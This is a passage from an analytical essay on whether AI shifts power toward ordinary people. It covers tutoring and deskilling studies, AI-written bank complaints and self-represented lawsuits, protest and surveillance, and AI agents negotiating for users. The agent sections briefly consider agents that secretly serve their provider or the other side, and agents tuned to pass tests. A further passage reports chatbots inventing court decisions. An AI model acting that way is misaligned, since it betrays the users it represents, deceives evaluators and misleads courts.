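The same advice can help one owner and hurt another. Suppose the adviser makes ten suggestions. Six would each add $20 to a shop's monthly profit, and four would each take away $30. An owner who follows all ten gains nothing. One who spots and skips three of the bad suggestions but follows the rest gains $90 a month. One who follows all the bad suggestions but finds half of the good ones too hard to carry out loses $60 a month.

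If a better adviser makes nine good suggestions and one bad one, even the owner who follows all of them gains $150. A repeat of the Kenyan trial with a current model might therefore find a smaller gap between strong and weak owners. The gap probably wouldn't disappear, because good advice depends on things the owner has to notice and mention, such as a rival that is about to close.

Experience also helped patent lawyers. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. However, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that less educated adults kept a modest part of their gains after they stopped using the AI. That study is a weak test of learning, since people only answered questions about the task they had just finished, but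 it is still evidence against the claim that AI helps only people who are already skilled.

### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

Skilled people may also become less skilled. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. Many clinics now use an image-recognition system that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

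*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of four Polish centres by Budzyń and colleagues. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centre introduced an AI system. The share in which they found an adenoma, a common precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study did not assign patients at random, so the later ones may have had fewer growths to find.

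A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and did not find this loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
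|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The system helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but there is no good evidence that they learned anything from it. They seem to have kept part of their improvement in the last phase, but they saw somewhat different patients then, and Pedersen and colleagues found almost no lasting change after adjusting for this. Some of these doctors did few colonoscopies in that phase, so the trial could have missed a modest gain.

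The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish doctors were using AI for some patients in the same months that they examined others without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any lapse in their attention could have worn off. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. A modest loss of skill among experienced doctors would be statistically consistent with both results, though the studies counted different kinds of growth.

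### When losing a skill means losing power

A doctor who gets worse at finding growths unaided, but always has the AI, may not have lost any power. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, makes this point with satellite navigation. A sailor who can no longer steer by the stars can still go where she wants if she has a satellite receiver. On the study's account, losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to judge things by her own values or to act on those values.

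This must often be right. Few people today can shoe a horse or spin wool, and they are no less free for it. But Sharma and colleagues deliberately define disempowerment by what happens to a person in a given situation, not by her underlying capacities. To apply their example to AI, we also need to know whether people can count on keeping the substitute, and whether they need the old skill to judge its answers.

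Satellite navigation is fairly secure. The United States government runs GPS, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. But Europe, Russia and China now have their own satellites, and none of these operators can easily cut off one sailor. Jamming is a more serious danger. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites.

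An AI tutor could be even more secure. Anyone can download Gemma 4 31B, the seven-cent tutor in the GRE study. A school with its own copy and a suitable computer could keep using it even if Google, its developer, withdrew every other service. The most capable models usually run only on their developers' computers, so people who rely on them have less protection. But for ordinary tutoring, the optimists have a good answer to the worry that a provider could take the benefit away.

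Their answer about judging the advice is weaker. A sailor can check her receiver against a lighthouse or a depth sounding without knowing the stars. A programmer who can't debug has no equally simple way to check AI-written code. Running it reveals only the faults that appear while she is watching. Shen and Tamkin chose to test debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need those skills to supervise AI. A second AI system could check the first, which would help if they made different mistakes, but she still couldn't tell which was right when they disagreed.

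The colonoscopy system falls in between. A doctor can check a spot it marks by looking closely and taking a sample, but she will notice a growth it misses only if she still searches for herself. The Kenyan owners needed their own judgement to get any benefit, so an adviser that gradually replaced that judgement would leave them worse off even if it kept working.

It also matters how many people lose the skill. A programmer who can't debug can ask a colleague who can, just as a navy needs only some officers who can use a sextant. But if a whole generation of junior programmers skips this part of their training, companies will eventually have no senior programmers who can debug. Each junior might still be choosing sensibly, because the AI helps her finish today's work and the shortage is years away.

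### Where the ability lasted

In Turkey, hints alone prevented the harm but did not raise test scores. The programmes that left students better off usually involved teachers. Nigerian teachers led the sessions with Copilot. In Li and colleagues' trial, most teachers required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) reports that students with access to both human tutors and AI did considerably better on standardized tests than students with AI alone. The gains were larger still when tutors approached students without waiting to be asked, which also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students.

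Teachers may matter partly because having access to a tutor isn't enough to get many people to use it. One teacher in the university trial said of the tool that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once". The Beijing students with free access to foreign news behaved similarly until someone gave them a reason to look.

Contractor and Reyes's undergraduates learned from plain ChatGPT without a teacher's guidance. But they worked under supervision in a quiet room, had been told to learn, and would earn more if they did. A pupil with homework due in an hour has other priorities, and so does a programmer whose manager counts finished tasks. Asking only for explanations took the programmers about two and a half minutes longer than handing everything over to the AI. That is little extra time for understanding the code, but a programmer under pressure would have to choose to spend it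 again on each new task.

None of these tutoring trials followed students for years. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, recommends giving students the same kind of support for several months and then testing them with outside exams. Li and colleagues come closest, with exams at the end of a term. Their results are good evidence that AI can leave students with more ability of their own.

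But those students' universities paid for teachers and made students take exams without AI. Drago and Laine fear that governments will spend less on education once they no longer need educated workers. If they did, anyone determined to learn could still use cheap AI tutors, but pupils who learn only when a teacher makes them try first would lose the most.

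## Complaints, lawsuits and protest

A bank customer who wants a refund may not care whether AI has taught her how to write a complaint. Zuckerberg's argument about superintelligent lawyers implies that she is now more likely to get the refund, because she can be as well prepared as the bank.

Evidence on complaints can show that more people complain, that more of them get what they want, or that customers have gained power relative to banks. These findings are easy to confuse. If complaints to a bank double and it still refunds one in ten, twice as many customers get refunds. But if the bank has also used its own AI to find three times as many dubious fees to charge, its customers as a group have lost power relative to the bank.

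### Better letters to the bank

Americans can complain about a bank or lender to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a government agency. The bureau forwards each complaint to the company for a response and publishes many of them in a database. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) describes this database. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) used 1.13 million of these complaints, from March 2015 to March 2024, to test whether AI helped people get relief, monetary or otherwise.

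They ran every complaint through a program that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text. They counted a complaint as AI-written if it scored at least 99% and as human-written if it scored 5% or less. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, almost no complaints counted as AI-written, but by March 2024, 9.8% did. Early use was heaviest in areas where many people spoke a language other than English at home.

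After ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief to 49.3% of people with AI-written complaints and 39.9% of people with human-written ones. The people who used AI may have differed in other ways, so Shin and colleagues used two measures of a complainant's area, the share of homes with internet access and the share of residents who spoke another language at home. They chose these as factors that made people more likely to use AI but had no other effect on companies' decisions. They estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 4.9 to 8.9. Neither measure predicted who got relief in the years before ChatGPT, which supports the method.

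AI may also have drawn in people who would not otherwise have complained, and their cases may have been different. To address this, Shin and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,010 people, most of whom had worked in finance. Participants read real complaints, some of which ChatGPT had edited for style without changing the facts, and rated how likely they would be to offer compensation. On a seven-point scale, the edited versions scored about 0.3 points higher, or 0.17 when the two versions were equally long. Participants were not spending an employer's money, but the results suggest that companies reward good writing as well as good claims. If so, AI removes an unfair disadvantage for people who write badly.

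The letters worked partly because a federal agency backed them. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* reports that by October 2025 the agency had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions and severely weakened its complaint programme. Banks now have less reason to take customers' letters seriously, even though the letters are as good as before.

### When everyone writes well

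At most a tenth of complainants in the study used AI, and Shin and colleagues could not see whether companies changed how they handled complaints as more of them did. The benefit to each person could shrink or disappear once everyone uses AI, because companies would learn less about the writer from a good letter.

For example, suppose 100 customers complain to a bank and 40 of them have valid claims. Without AI, 30 of these 40 write a good letter, and so do 15 of the other 60. The bank can't cheaply check the facts, so it pays anyone whose letter suggests that the claim is more likely than not to be valid.

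| Who uses AI | Good letters | Share of these with valid claims | Customers the bank pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 | 67% | 45 |
| Only the 10 people with valid claims who write badly | 55 | 73% | 55 |
| Everyone | 100 | 40% | 0 |

If AI helps only wronged customers who write badly, they get their money and a good letter becomes better evidence that a customer was wronged. If everyone uses it, the bank learns nothing from the letters and stops paying until it finds another way to sort them. Shin and colleagues found that AI users would have been less likely to get relief without it, which may mean that early use resembled the middle row. But this could be because they wrote badly or because their claims were weak, and the data don't fully separate the two.

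Something like the bottom row has happened in one job market. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small coding jobs and workers apply with a short proposal and a price, typically between $30 and $250. Before chatbots were common, employers favoured workers who tailored their proposals to the job. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another improved a worker's chances as much as cutting her price by $26. Employers had good reason for this preference, because workers who took trouble over the proposal were more likely to finish the job.

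After chatbots spread, employers were willing to pay far less for a tailored proposal. Tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated what would happen if proposals carried no information. They modeled the market as it was before chatbots and removed the proposals, leaving employers to choose by price and by what they could see of a worker's record.

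| | Change without informative proposals |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Workers' total gains from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gains | up by less than 1% |

Able workers lose because they tend to charge more and employers can tell little about their ability from their records. Every worker in this simulation receives a free writing tool, yet workers as a group are worse off and employers are not. In the model, employers find no substitute for the proposals. Real employers can set tests or hold interviews, which would help able workers but take up every applicant's time.

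Companies can also find other ways to screen complaints, and their choice affects whose complaints get through. If a bank asks for a statement showing the disputed fee, it sorts people by whether their claims are valid, but if it makes them wait an hour on the telephone, it sorts them by how much free time they have. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, lawyers advise companies to set up a consistent process for assessing AI-assisted lawsuits early, both to control costs and to respond fairly. If companies judge the facts, this could help people with good cases, who might not have to go to court.

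### Going to court without a lawyer

American courts have to accept far more than a bank does, and the number of people suing without a lawyer has risen sharply. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer, but in the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8%. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

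The rise appeared in nearly every state. It came in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the early work is writing a clear account of what happened. There was almost no rise in patent and securities cases, which need long expert work. Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 randomly chosen complaints and found AI-generated text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Lawyers had written some of these complaints, so 18% isn't the rate among people without lawyers.

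This evidence fits the idea that AI brought people to court, but Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved it. The number of plaintiffs without lawyers about doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. Georgetown Law suggests hardship as a cause, because people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. That fits the data poorly, since those people would be defendants. Georgetown Law also suggests that people have to bring their own cases when federal agencies stop enforcing consumer and civil rights law. This explanation is stronger and could account for part of the jump in 2025, though the numbers were already climbing in 2024.

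Georgetown Law also objects that AI detectors make mistakes, especially with people whose first language isn't English. But the detector used here flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms can't explain much of the increase. It may well have missed complaints in which people rewrote the AI's text.

### What the newcomers won

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints that looked AI-written with others filed in the same period, all by people without lawyers. ("Pro se" is the legal term for representing oneself.) Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints that had sentences of similar length, words that chatbots favour and a varied vocabulary. The flagged complaints looked more professional, typically citing 6.0 legal sources per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the others. But of the cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6%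 of the others, and the flagged cases tended to end earlier.

Very few people in either group won a judgment. Among cases with a clear winner, plaintiffs won about 3 of 47 flagged cases and 28 of 333 others, too few wins to show a difference. The method mainly flags people who pasted in a chatbot's prose. Someone who used AI to understand the law and then wrote her own complaint would count as unflagged, so the comparison could make AI look less useful than it is.

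Shah and Levy compared outcomes for people without lawyers before and after AI, and found little change. Among cases that ended within six months, judges dismissed 60% before and 63% after. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%. The small change in dismissals is compatible with Cohen-Sasson's result. The flagged cases made up less than a fifth of those he compared, so a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher in those cases would raise the overall rate by only about 1.3 points.

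The number of cases roughly doubled while the success rate stayed similar, so more people got something. Settlements within six months rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Nobody has published what these settlements were worth, and some companies may have paid a small sum to avoid a larger legal bill. Still, hundreds more people each quarter reached an agreement with the party they sued. The gain came from more people suing, and there is little sign that AI made individual cases much stronger.

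AI seems to have brought in newcomers as well as helping habitual litigants. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in it before, compared with 70% of the others. But the newcomers were not mainly the poorest. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a court fee waiver fell from 42% to 36%. Cohen-Sasson also points out that being heard in court can matter even to people who lose, and that someone whose case is dismissed is better placed than someone who could never bring it.

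### Fifty filings and a shredder

AI help has left some people worse off. Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* describes Donald Sauve, a Minnesota man who sued his former wife, her lawyer and a judge. The court dismissed his handwritten complaint in less than a month. Three months later he used ChatGPT and Claude to return with a typed complaint and 50 further filings. The court dismissed that case too, and the chief judge ordered staff to shred anything else he sent.

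In *Absurd AI-Powered Lawsuits Are Causing Chaos in Courts*, Harrison Dupré describes a Florida couple whose dispute with a homeowners' association began over a few hundred dollars in late fees. The couple used AI to produce up to a dozen filings a day and accused the association and its lawyers of racketeering. The court dismissed their claims and barred them from bringing the same ones again. In *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, Colbert (2026) recalls similar filings from her time at a Minneapolis firm that defends companies. Those filings looked increasingly professional but were still legally unsound.

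Chatbots also invent court decisions. In January 2026 a federal appeals court in Chicago warned that people without lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file, after one apparently cited cases that didn't exist. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of rulings on material invented by AI, which passed 1,000 entries in 2026. Many concern people without lawyers, though lawyers appear often too. A lawyer can at least check a citation in a database she already pays for. According to Futurism's *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"*, some opponents' legal bills have risen from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands, and judges often order the person who filed the papers to pay.

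Judges must handle all of this in the same number of hours. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* quotes a judge in Washington state who used to see one or two motions from a person without a lawyer and says "now they can file 10 motions in 20 minutes". By 2025, cases involving people without lawyers were generating, in their first six months, 158% more entries in each federal court's records than before AI. Most of that increase came from a rise in the number of cases, and the rest from a 38% rise in entries per case. Cases with lawyers on both sides produced 23% more entries each, so lawyers are writing more too.

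Cases were not yet taking longer in Shah and Levy's data. If the extra filings start to slow courts down, everyone who needs a judge will wait longer, including people with excellent claims. Courts are already adding filters. California put more than twice as many people on its list of vexatious litigants in part of 2026 as in all of 2022, and people on such lists generally need permission to sue. Some courts are testing AI for debt cases and routine tasks. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrates or to a new lower court that would rely mostly on AI.

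That could help a tenant with a straightforward claim who now waits months for a hearing, provided she could appeal to a human judge. A less visible loss is that judges might read filings by people without lawyers less generously. American judges are supposed to look for a valid claim under the clumsy wording of these filings. This is easier to do with a two-page letter than with 50 polished documents, and a judge who has read many such documents may start to skim.

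Institutions can use the same tools to bring cases. Georgetown Law cites evidence that companies use AI to file debt-collection suits in bulk in state courts, where over 90% of American civil cases take place. Many collectors win by default because the debtor never responds. If AI lets a collector sue ten times as many people and helps one in five of them answer, more debtors will defend themselves than before, but more will also lose without a hearing. We can't tell from federal figures on plaintiffs without lawyers whether this is happening, or which side AI has favoured overall.

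### Phones and protest

People acting together have different problems from a lone complainant. Someone thinking of joining a protest needs to know that others are angry too and will turn up. She can learn both when people can communicate easily.

The economists Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei tested whether mobile phones increase protest in *Liberation Technology* (2020), using maps of phone coverage and records of protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012. Phone companies may have built first in cities where people protested anyway, so they compared areas with more and less lightning, which damages equipment and slowed the spread of coverage. They found that phones increased protest during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about and less to lose by taking a day off work. In better times phones made little difference. People with phones reacted more strongly to bad economic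 news and to whether others around them were protesting.

This is good evidence that communication helps people act on grievances they already have. Most of the phones could do little more than call and text, so the effect didn't depend on sophisticated technology. But the study counted protests and did not measure whether the protesters got what they wanted.

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth reports success rates for the largest campaigns, those that try to overthrow a government or win independence. About 65% of the nonviolent ones succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% of those since 2010, when such campaigns became more common than ever. If campaigns are half as likely to succeed but twice as common, the number of victories stays the same. A lower success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean fewer victories, though it does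 mean that the typical protester is less likely to see one.

Chenoweth thinks digital organizing has played a part in the decline. Campaigns in the 1990s involved an average of 2.7% of the population at their peak, compared with only 1.3% for those since 2010. Recent movements have also relied more on marches, which are quick to arrange online, and less on strikes, which take longer to prepare and put more pressure on the authorities. But phones and social media may not have caused the decline. Governments have also learned from one another how to deal with protest, and people may have begun to attempt campaigns in countries where success was always unlikely.

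A march can also lose its meaning as a signal, much as a tailored job application did. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that the 1963 March on Washington impressed politicians partly because it had taken months of work. A movement that could bring together a quarter of a million people without modern technology could clearly do other things, such as win elections. When people can fill a square after a week of posts, a government can infer less from the crowd about what they could do next.

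### What organizers have done with AI

Few uses of AI by organizers are well documented so far, and most of them add to older methods. During Kenya's protests against a tax bill in 2024, programmers released free chatbots that explained the bill and listed corruption scandals. The president withdrew the bill after huge crowds marched and protesters died, so the chatbots probably deserve little of the credit. In 2025 the artist Kyle McDonald launched a website that used facial recognition to identify Los Angeles police officers from photographs. In Britain a company began selling AI-written objections to planning applications. The objections cite the relevant policies and take minutes to produce.

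Emailed objections are the easiest complaints for a government to disregard. In May 2025 Kenyan police arrested Rose Njeri, a software developer, for making a website that let people email parliament their objections to that year's tax bill. Prosecutors accused her of interfering with a computer system. A court threw out the charge within weeks, but a parliament learns little from objections if it treats a large volume of email as an attack.

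The comments an agency receives sometimes misrepresent public opinion. In June 2025 southern California's air-quality board rejected rules meant to phase out gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that a consultant had used an AI-powered platform to generate the comments, and that some of the supposed senders, when officials contacted them, knew nothing about the comments in their names. Real residents who wrote in on either side had to compete with invented ones. This tactic probably favours well-funded organizations, which can use it more easily than a group of neighbours can.

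Young Nepalis had the greatest success with digital organizing in 2025, though chat groups mattered more than AI. In September the government blocked 26 social media and messaging services, and growing protests over corruption escalated. Dozens of people died, and the prime minister resigned within days. Protesters then debated on Discord, a chat service, and voted for a former chief justice, who became interim prime minister. As in Marienberg, the authorities had taken away something people used every day. The case shows that easy communication can still change who governs when enough people are prepared to take great risks.

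### Facial recognition in China

Governments can also use AI against protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues combined records of Chinese government contracts with reports of local unrest. Local authorities bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and later unrest was then less likely than it would otherwise have been.

To test whether the technology was responsible, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. Rain and temperature affect how likely people are to protest. In places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that favoured protest led to fewer protests than it did elsewhere. Their records of unrest come from media reports, which the government censors, so part of the effect might reflect what journalists could publish. The police may also have tightened control in other ways at the same time. Even so, this is some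 of the best evidence that AI can shift power from a population to its government.

The companies that won these contracts went on to develop more products, including commercial ones. Unrest therefore led to contracts that improved the technology, and the better technology made further unrest harder. Protesters got no similar benefit, because they don't usually hire software firms. McDonald's website and a Chinese police department use the same kind of technology, but the police have the cameras, the identity photographs and the power to arrest the people they recognize.

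The police gain most from identifying people when those people gather in public. Chenoweth urges movements to depend less on marches and more on strikes and other forms of noncooperation. A camera can identify a dock worker who has stayed away from work, and the police can threaten him, but somebody still has to unload the ship. If AI systems and robots could unload it, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, strikes would also lose much of their force.

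## AI agents that bargain for people

A dock worker can bargain because somebody needs the ship unloaded. People could also bargain over what others may do to them, such as filling their street with diesel fumes, but they rarely try, because arranging a deal would cost more than it was worth. Séb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI could make such deals almost free to arrange. Krier leads frontier policy work at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having an AI agent, software that negotiates on their behalf with other people's agents. Individuals could then put a price on harms, form coalitions in moments and leave less to central authorities.

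### The confectioner and the doctor

Krier takes the idea from the economist Ronald Coase. One of Coase's cases was *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), in which a London confectioner's heavy machinery disturbed the doctor next door after the doctor built a new consulting room (Essential Scholars, 2023). Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that stopping the confectioner would harm him, so we should ask how to avoid the more serious harm instead of asking only how to stop the confectioner, as most people would.

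Suppose the machines earn the confectioner £100 a year and cost the doctor £60 in lost patients. If the doctor has a right to quiet, the confectioner can pay him £80 to put up with the noise, and both gain. If the confectioner has a right to make noise, the doctor would pay at most £60 to stop it, which isn't enough. The machines run either way, but the doctor is £80 better off if he has a right to quiet.

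This assumes that bargaining is free. If the two men had to spend £50 on lawyers to reach an agreement, more than the £40 they stood to gain between them, a doctor with a right to quiet would have the machines stopped. Economists call such expenses transaction costs. They include finding the people affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. Coase knew that these costs are often high, and Krier thinks they are the main reason governments impose blunt rules instead of leaving people to make their own deals.

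### A delivery truck and a factory

In Krier's first example, a delivery company wants to send a truck down a street where a child with asthma lives. The parents' agent asks a high price for diesel fumes, and the neighbours' agents add prices of their own. The truck's agent compares the total with the cost of a detour. If using the street saves the company $3 and the households ask for $2 in total, the company pays and the truck drives through, but if they ask for $5, the truck takes the detour. When a neighbour in labour needs to reach hospital, the agents drop the price to zero.

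But the trucks that take the detour pass other people's homes. If households on a rich street ask for 20 cents each and households on a poor one ask for 5, most trucks will use the poor street. Its residents will receive some money, which they don't now, but their children will breathe the fumes.

In Krier's larger example, a factory wants to increase its emissions, which would affect 10,000 residents. Suppose the increase is worth $2 million to the factory and does $150 of harm to the average resident, or $1.5 million in all. A payment of $175 to each resident would leave both the factory and the average resident better off. But if reaching each resident and getting their agreement costs $100, the negotiation costs $1 million, twice the $500,000 the deal would gain. If agents can do it for $1 per resident, the cost falls to $10,000 and the deal can go ahead. In Krier's version, the residents'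 agents immediately form a coalition and name a single price.

The residents can name a price only if the law lets them refuse. If the factory already has the right to emit, they would have to pay it more than $2 million to stop, but clean air is worth only $1.5 million to them. Their agents would work just as quickly but get them nothing. Krier accepts that the starting rights matter, calling them "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would begin with the rights that courts have built up over centuries and let democratic politics change them.

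### Problems that Krier concedes

Krier knows that one resident could hold out for most of the gain. He suggests a bargaining club, in which each resident privately enters the least she would accept and the software makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the factory. Everyone in the club receives the same payment, so a resident who overstates her minimum can't get more than her neighbours, and she risks getting nothing.

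The club still has to decide what to do about someone who really does need a high payment. If the asthmatic child's mother would need $5,000, paying everyone that much would cost the factory $50 million. The residents must either lose the deal or accept it over her objection. Easier communication doesn't remove people's reasons to exaggerate what they need, and in 1990 the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that bargaining rules can't always solve this problem. When each person has a veto and is the only one who knows their own costs, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if a deal would benefit them all.

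Krier suggests charging people who keep naming extreme prices a yearly fee proportional to the price, modelled on a property tax in which owners declare their homes' value. At 2%, the mother would pay $100 a year to keep asking for $5,000. A rich neighbour who was only posturing could afford that more easily. Krier would also make any coalition that blocks a project compensate the people harmed by the blocking, such as renters who could have lived in a new building. This would make it harder for homeowners to keep newcomers out, but making people pay to refuse takes away part of their right to do so.

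Unequal wealth is a more basic difficulty. Krier grants that a poor farmer might sell his rights cheaply because he needs cash. He proposes giving poor people public vouchers, or a basic allowance of computing power to use as they like, so that they have capable agents. He would also settle some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes instead of money. The vouchers would help people bargain but wouldn't make them less desperate for the payment. Somebody also has to decide which questions go to a vote and which to the highest bidder, and agents can't make that decision by bidding.

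Krier also concedes that rulers can't make binding promises. A government can promise not to seize its citizens' property and then seize it anyway, because no higher authority can enforce the promise. He proposes making seizures and bribes easier to see, and having AI audit public spending, settle disputes and watch for corruption. But exposure only restrains rulers who have reason to fear the public, and automating much of the government could give them less reason to.

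Krier would keep the state. Courts would still have to make the trucking company pay what it owed, and the police would still have to stop anyone who tried to release a deadly virus, a danger he says no bargain can handle.

### A market run by Claude

Nobody has yet run a negotiation like the one over the factory. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which introduces a test of whether self-interested AI agents cooperate, calls contracts that agents negotiate and carry out themselves "largely unexplored". But there has been a small trial with real people and real belongings.

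In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let the company's Claude models buy and sell goods on their behalf for a week in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude, in an interview of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, the office messaging service, without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned, and the employees exchanged the goods.

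Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel and honoured the deals from only one. In two versions, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Employees didn't know which model they had.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
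| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher, possibly by chance |
| Fairness of a deal, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05, against 4.06 for Haiku |

The median price was $12, so these differences are substantial. In one case, the same broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference, so tougher instructions probably couldn't have made up for being represented by Haiku.

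Employees with the weaker agent did not seem to notice that they had done worse. After the trading, Anthropic showed employees their results from all four markets, still without saying which models had produced them, and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people in general preferred Opus results at that rate, a test with only 28 people would detect the preference about one time in six, so employees may have had a faint sense that they did better with Opus. But in ordinary life a seller sees only one price for her bike and can't compare it with what another agent would have got.

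The trial is good evidence that a stronger model can get better prices, because the models were assigned at random. It is weaker evidence of how large the advantage would be elsewhere. The employees were volunteers who were comfortable with AI and were trading cheap belongings with colleagues. No company was trying to trick their agents, and nobody stood to lose a home or a job. Participants' high opinion of the service, which 46% said they would pay for, is even weaker evidence about the wider public. People might also notice a disadvantage more easily if the gap in quality were larger or the stakes were higher.

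Upgrading agents may also become a kind of arms race. A better agent gets a seller $2.68 more, but a better agent for the buyer lowers the price by $2.45. Each person gains by upgrading, yet if everyone upgrades, prices end up almost where they started. There is also little sign that Opus increased trade overall, since the real market produced 186 deals and the other three, one of which also used only Opus, averaged 199. Zuckerberg may well be right that people with equally good AI would keep one another in check, but they would have to keep paying to stay equal.

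### An agent's loyalty

Krier expects competition to keep agents loyal. He argues that users would soon identify an agent that served someone else's interests and switch to another with almost no difficulty. Project Deal makes this doubtful. Employees couldn't tell a weak agent from a strong one even after seeing the results, and an agent that had quietly favoured the other side would have produced much the same results. Independent testers could do better than users by running many agents through the same deals, as Anthropic did, provided companies didn't tune their agents to the tests.

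The company that supplies an agent may have reasons to influence it. In *The Coasean Singularity*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to cut transaction costs dramatically but leave open whether people will be better off overall. They compare an agent that a shopper brings with her from site to site with one that an online shop lends her. The borrowed agent costs little and works smoothly with the shop's systems, but it may steer her towards whatever earns the shop most, and she can't take it elsewhere. Shops could also slow down or block agents that shoppers bring. The economists therefore want rules that let people move their agents between companies.

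They also show what a loyal agent could do. Many people sign phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones, and companies profit from the mistake. An agent that checked the user's past bills could prevent it. An agent could also start negotiating a holiday rental eighteen months ahead and continue for as long as it took, because it wouldn't get tired or have to stop for other tasks. A job applicant who is afraid to ask about maternity leave could have her agent ask, under rules that required every applicant's agent to ask the same questions. She would then get the information without raising suspicion, which she can rarely do now.

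Shahidi and colleagues expect some sellers to respond by making their prices harder to compare, and others by charging each customer as much as her agent reveals she would pay. To bargain well for its user, an agent needs detailed information about her, which is also the information the other side would most like to have. In one of Krier's own examples, a health insurer's agent examines a customer's eating habits and offers her a discount if she lets her agent discourage her from buying sugary food. If most customers accept, anyone who keeps her diet private pays more.

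Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has built a programme around similar hopes. The programme's thesis (Obadia, 2026) describes a future of many agents that act as people's "faithful representatives". Krier expects an agent to obey the law first, then its provider's terms, and its user only within those limits. Human lawyers have limits too, but their clients' opponents don't usually set them. A customer in a dispute with her agent's provider would need an agent from another source, because the provider's terms would bind her own.

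### The case for larger firms

Krier draws on Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners must fail because so much useful knowledge is local and hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI undermines that argument (*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, 2025). AI can turn what a shopkeeper knows about her customers into data that a head office can copy, and it lets the head office use far more data than any human manager could. They expect larger firms and less independence for local managers.

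Their model has a chain of N cafés and a head office that can keep track of K of them. Coordination multiplies the payoff to a manager's effort by λ, and α is the share of that payoff she could get on her own. Once her knowledge can move to the head office, central ownership is certain to create more value, in a simple version where all the cafés are alike, if

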